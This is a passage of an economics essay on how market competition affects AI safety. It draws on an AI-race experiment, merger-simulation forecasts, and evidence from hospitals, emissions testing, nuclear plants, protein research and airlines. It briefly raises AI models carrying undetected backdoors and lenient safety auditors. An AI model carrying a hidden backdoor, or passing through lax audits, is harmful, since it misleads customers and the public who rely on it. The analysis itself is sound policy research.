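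The Hugging Face incident is a third candidate because it gave OpenAI more reason than its rivals to fear another accident. OpenAI became more cautious afterwards, but a proper test would compare its testing times with those of Google or Anthropic before and after July. Even that comparison would cover only a handful of companies, so one unusual model could determine the result.

### A race in the laboratory

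Experimenters can create changes that rarely occur in markets. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play as companies in a technology race and analysed the choices of 338 subjects in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds in expectation. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

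A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. Every subject had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment tests how people respond to a risk they bear themselves, not to more competition.

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always play Safe | Average earnings if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices observed |
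|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 0% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60%, players never choose Safe in equilibrium, though both would be better off if they always did. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win, and in a nine-round race it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 103. Subjects chose Safe 44% of the time, which avoided part of the loss from equilibrium play.

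At 90%, winning an unsafe race is worse than losing it. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and earns about 17 points without risk, while the winner expects about 12. The equilibrium therefore switches from all Unsafe to all Safe, but subjects played Unsafe just as often as at 60%.

The last row of the table overstates how far subjects were from equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the equilibria for only four rules: always Safe, always Unsafe, and copying the rival's last choice after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At 90%, copying after a Safe start is the only equilibrium among these four. But against a rival who follows that rule, a player who switches from Safe to Unsafe in the fifth round earns about 64 points on average instead of 59. So all Safe is not an equilibrium when players can use any rule. At 10% and 60%,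 it is still an equilibrium for both players to always choose Unsafe, because a player who falls even half a step behind loses the whole prize.

The effect of risk on behaviour was small. The researchers found no difference in their preregistered comparison of the 60% and 90% risk groups. They then added a 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe more often by about a third of a standard deviation. That difference was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

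The 10% group also took part later, and 69% of its subjects were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the forecast that people become more careful when their own risk rises.

Subjects reacted more strongly to each other. After choosing Safe, a subject had 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. This pattern resembles strategic complements and the conditional promises of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of it reflects differences between pairs, because two people who both like risk will often play Unsafe together without reacting to each other. Allowing for these differences lowers the odds ratio to 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

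The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but there is only mixed evidence that being behind makes subjects choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a subject's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant in a version of the analysis that leaves out the subject's first choice. When the subject had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with more Unsafe choices. Players usually get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so people who like risk tend to be in front, which could hide a fear of falling behind. An experimenter could separate the effect of being behind from the effect of liking risk by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start.

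## How similar forecasts have done in other industries

The behavior of OpenAI and Anthropic fits several models at once, so it is a weak test of how well such models forecast. Forecasts in other industries have a longer record, mostly for mergers. A merger removes an independent competitor on a known date, and competition authorities want to predict its effect on prices.

### How economists simulate a merger

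The usual forecasting tool is a merger simulation, which *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025) divides into three steps. First, the economist estimates demand, meaning how many customers a product loses when its price rises and where they go. Second, the economist assumes a form of competition, usually that each firm sets its most profitable price given its rivals' prices. That assumption implies a markup, and subtracting it from the price gives the firm's cost, which outsiders rarely see. Third, the economist puts the merging products under one owner and solves for the new equilibrium.

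Suppose two firms each sell 100 packs of painkillers a day at a price of 10. If one firm raises its price by 1, it loses 20 customers, 5 of whom switch to the other firm. If 10 is its most profitable price, the extra 100 it would earn from the customers who stay must equal the profit it would lose on the 20 who leave. It therefore makes 5 on each pack, and its cost is also 5.

After a merger, the 5 customers who switch still buy from the same company, so raising prices costs it less. How far prices rise depends on the assumptions:

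| Assumption | Price after the merger |
|---|---|
| Straight-line demand | 10.83 |
| Constant elasticity of demand | 15.00 |
| Straight-line demand, and the merger cuts costs by a third | 10.00 |
| Straight-line demand, and the firms already coordinated their prices | 10.00 |

The forecast ranges from no change to a 50% rise, although prices, sales and switching before the merger are the same in every row.

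Checking a forecast of how a merger will affect prices requires an estimate of what prices would have been without it. In *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement*, Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2009) imagine two large refiners in the American Midwest merging on 1 January 2008. Petrol there cost about $3.03 a gallon just before that date, $4.03 six months later and $1.57 at the end of the year. The rise and fall mostly followed the price of crude oil, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed both to the merger. Economists therefore usually compare the merging firms' prices with those of similar products that the merger did not affect.

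### Predicted and actual prices

*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2006) simulated five US airline mergers from the 1980s and found that the standard method was generally inaccurate. According to Ashenfelter and colleagues, the predicted price changes were off by 10 percentage points on average. The simulations also ranked the mergers badly. Northwest's merger with Republic was predicted to raise prices the most but raised them the least, and Continental's merger with People Express raised them the most despite having one of the smallest predicted rises. *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Linder 2023), a master's thesis, did the same for three later airline mergers and also found the forecasts inaccurate.

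Forecasts for consumer goods have been wrong in similar ways. Weinberg and Hosken (2008) simulated one merger between motor oil brands and another between breakfast syrup brands. The simulations typically predicted a larger price rise for syrup, but only motor oil prices rose. In *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations*, Weinberg (2011) simulated Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands. The simulation predicted a price rise of about 1%, but direct estimates put the actual rise at 5% or more.

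The best-known success comes from Sweden, where GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought the painkiller company AstraZeneca Tika (AZT) in 2009. They were the only two sellers of paracetamol without a prescription. Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, compared the price changes with a simulation they had prepared for the competition authority before the merger, so they could not have adjusted the model to fit the outcome. These figures come from Björnerstedt and Verboven's 2013 working paper:

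| Products | Predicted price change | Actual price change |
|---|---|---|
| Both merging firms | +34% | +42% |
| AZT, the larger firm | +21% | +43% |
| GSK, the smaller firm | +60% | +46% |
| Rivals' ibuprofen | +1% | 0% |
| Rivals' aspirin-type products | +1% | +11% |

The model's average forecast was close to the merging firms' actual price rise, and closer still to their 35% rise relative to rivals' prices. Its forecasts for the individual firms were much worse. It predicted that the smaller firm's prices would rise nearly three times as much as the larger firm's, but the two rises were almost equal. It also failed to predict the rise in aspirin prices.

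The authority allowed the merger, partly because the government was about to end the state pharmacy monopoly and the authority expected new sellers to enter. Few entered in the first two years. The simulation had assumed a fixed number of competitors, which was more accurate than the authority's expectation.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) tested merger simulation on 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods, because a small sample can make the method look better or worse than it is. Predicted price changes were typically larger than actual ones. But full simulations identified the mergers with large price changes better than either simpler approximations or the rules of thumb that authorities apply to market concentration.

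Part of the overprediction may be a selection effect. Authorities try to block mergers they expect to raise prices, so a merger that is simulated to raise prices sharply usually goes ahead only if officials have some reason to doubt the simulation. Economists can check forecasts only for mergers that went ahead, so their sample would include a disproportionate number of forecasts that were too high.

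An earlier study, *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, estimates that the average effect of mergers in consumer packaged goods was between −0.6% and 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. A forecast of no change for every merger would therefore typically have missed by about 4.0 to 7.5 points. In that industry, a simulation that missed by 10 points, as the airline simulations did, would be less accurate than forecasting no change.

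### Where the errors came from

In Peters's 2003 working paper, the entry of new airlines and shifts in demand after the merger had relatively small effects on air fares. Changes in costs or in how the airlines competed accounted for most of the gap between simulated and actual fares. Linder likewise traced most of the error in the simulations of the three later mergers to such changes.

Choosing the wrong demand curve in the first place is a much bigger problem. The Swedish competition authority received these forecasts for paracetamol prices, all from the same sales data:

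| Demand | Form of competition | No cost savings | Costs fall by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers spend a fixed budget | Independent pricing | +34% | +5% |
| Buyers spend a fixed budget | Partial coordination | +28% | 0% |
| Buyers choose single units | Independent pricing | +13% | +2% |
| Buyers choose single units | Partial coordination | +16% | +9% |

Changing the demand curve lowers the forecast from 34% to 13%, and assuming cost savings lowers it to 5%. Assuming that the firms already coordinated partly before the merger has a smaller effect in this case. *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation* (Werden, Froeb and Scheffman, 2004) proposed that experts should have to justify every choice likely to matter this much, or show how changing it affects the forecast.

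Björnerstedt and Verboven had reason to prefer the first row, because its markups were closer to those implied by the companies' own cost figures. With independent pricing, the fixed-budget curve implied an average markup of 49% of the price, which was broadly in line with the cost figures, while the single-unit curve implied 16%, which was well below them. The same check could help to choose between a straight-line and a constant-elasticity curve for tokens, which imply very different price falls, but developers keep the cost of running their models private.

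Costs and the form of competition are harder to separate, because the method calculates costs by subtracting an assumed markup from the price. If the assumption about competition is wrong, the calculated costs will be wrong too. Peters nevertheless concluded in his published paper that the airlines' departures from the assumed form of competition were an important part of the error.

Chiang and colleagues tested a standard merger simulation on the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways. A comparison of routes affected by the merger with other routes suggests that the merger raised fares by 2.9%. The simulation predicted an average rise of 6.7%. Its median prediction was only 1.5%, but it forecast rises of up to 40% on a few routes where the merged airline would face only a very small rival. Chiang and colleagues then kept the same demand estimates but trained a neural network on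 past data to predict fares from market shares and costs. The average predicted rise fell to 2.2%, and the squared error of the predicted fares fell by 82%, so the typical error fell by more than half. Most of the simulation's squared error therefore came from its assumptions about costs and competition, although the test doesn't show how much came from each.

This remedy needs many separate markets with different numbers of competitors. Airlines have thousands of routes, but developers of leading AI models mostly sell to the whole world at one list price. The hosts of open-weight models are more like airlines, since dozens of them sell different sets of models, so a similar method might work there.

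*Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger*, by Greenfield, Kreisle and Williams, tested the quantity model behind the oligopoly price formula on Tesoro's 2013 purchase of BP's Los Angeles refinery, which had little if any effect on petrol prices. The standard model implied less plausible profit margins than a version that added small sellers who take the market price as given. Small hosts of open-weight models might be such sellers in the token market. If so, a formula that counted only the large developers would overstate those developers' markups.

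### When buyers can see quality

For safety, economists have mostly measured what happened when competition changed, rather than checking forecasts made in advance. The results are mixed, partly because buyers can judge some kinds of quality much better than others.

Competition among British hospitals had different results under two reforms. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts on price as well as quality. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that hospitals with more competitors had shorter waiting times but higher death rates among heart-attack patients. Buyers could see waiting times, but nobody published the death rates. In 2006, the English health service let patients choose their hospital, at prices fixed by the government. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced stronger competition.

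Airline passengers can easily tell whether a flight is late. Among the studies that Linder reviews, Mazzeo (2003) found more delays on routes with little competition, and Chen and Gayle (2019) found that two large mergers lowered quality on routes where the merging airlines had competed.

AI buyers can compare speed, price and test scores before they pay. A business also soon notices if an AI agent oversteps its instructions, so competition may well improve that kind of safety. Rare or hidden faults are harder for buyers to see, like the hospitals' unpublished death rates. A customer can't detect a backdoor that safety training has missed, and a developer could spend less on looking for backdoors and use the money to make its model faster.

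### When someone else bears the harm

Customers may also prefer the less safe product because other people bear the harm. In a 2013 paper, Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and their coauthors studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. Stations with more local competitors passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass, but everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. Limits on what stations could charge probably made this worse, because leniency was one of the few ways left to attract customers.

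Stations with many competitors were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Because stations choose where to open, drivers near a cluster of them might own cleaner cars, but that would not explain why these stations lost more of those customers.

Some AI customers, such as those who want a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests, are in the same position as the car owner. Developers would also be in that position if they could choose among competing safety auditors. An auditor that failed a model might lose the developer's business to a more lenient one, and adding auditors would make the problem worse.

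Nuclear power gave the opposite result. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies selling electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would make the reactors less safe. In a 2014 paper, Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept, before and after the sales, on measures such as fires and workers' radiation exposure. She found no evidence that safety had deteriorated, and on some measures it had improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found in 2012 that the sales and the consolidation of ownership that followed raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly by shortening shutdowns.

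A likely reason is that many safety faults also stop a reactor from earning money. At an electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down. A regulated utility could still recover much of its cost from customers during a shutdown, but the new owners could not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept inspectors at every plant and could order a reactor to close, so even a fault that did not interrupt production could become expensive.

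AI developers have a similar incentive when a fault interrupts their own business, as it did when OpenAI paused training for 11 days. A model that helps a customer build a weapon does not interrupt the developer's business until someone notices, and most of the harm falls on outsiders. The nuclear result is therefore encouraging for everyday reliability, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophes.

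### When being first pays

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied how racing affects research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database records when a team collected its data, when it deposited the structure and how good the structure is by objective measures. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Proteins with higher predicted citations drew more competing teams, and those teams finished sooner and produced worse structures.

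Hill and Stein tested whether work on important proteins was worse simply because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at publicly funded consortia whose scientists had less reason to care about publishing first. The link between a protein's potential and poor quality was weaker in the consortia's work, which suggests that the race to publish caused much of the loss in quality.

In a separate study, Hill and Stein found that a team that lost a race still received about 45% of the two teams' combined citations, so the prize for winning was smaller than the rush implies. Scientists they surveyed expected the losing team to receive a smaller share. As in Qi's game of AI releases, a small advantage can cause a lot of rushing, especially if competitors overestimate it.

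It is unclear how much AI developers gain by releasing first. Many businesses buy from more than one developer, which suggests that a rival's head start does a developer little harm. Altman's "code red" suggests that OpenAI thought otherwise. The rushed structures also suggest that transparency alone may not prevent rushing. Any expert could look up a structure's quality in the database, but teams still rushed because whoever published first got the credit.

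### When profits are thin

Competition can also affect safety by reducing the money available for it. In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, Nancy Rose found that lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly at smaller airlines. Yet accident rates continued to fall after the United States deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, which made the industry much more competitive. Both findings can be true because better aircraft and navigation made flying safer on all airlines, while a struggling airline could still be more dangerous than a profitable one. Weak management could also cause both low profits and accidents, in which case more money would not have made an airline safer.

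If this pattern carries over to AI, falling token prices threaten safety more at small developers than at large ones. But a developer with patient investors can pay for safety work while losing money, so its ability to raise money may matter more than its profit margin.

### Limits of the comparison

These studies all measure harms that happen often. Suppose a change of ownership doubled a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Over ten years, 50 reactors would have an expected 0.1 meltdowns instead of 0.05, and the most likely number would be zero in both cases. Fires and radiation doses could fall while the risk of a meltdown doubled, and researchers could not detect the increase from the data. Any attempt to judge catastrophic risk from an AI developer's ordinary incidents has the same problem.

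Airlines and nuclear plants competed under regulators that licensed and inspected them and could shut them down. Competition might have had worse effects without that supervision. The American review framework for AI models, by contrast, is voluntary.

Another weakness of the merger record is that most forecasts about AI concern firms entering a market, whereas a merger usually leaves the same products on sale under fewer owners. A new developer adds a product and may bring chips or ideas that its rivals lack. Ashenfelter and colleagues describe a court case in which the American government used past store openings and closings to predict how a merger of the office-supply chains Staples and Office Depot would affect prices. This method works only if opening a store lowers prices by as much as closing one raises them.

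Painkillers and motor oil change little from year to year, which suits merger simulation because the method holds products fixed. AI models and the cost of running them change much faster. A merger simulation for AI could correctly estimate the effect of losing a competitor and still be no use for forecasting next year's token price.
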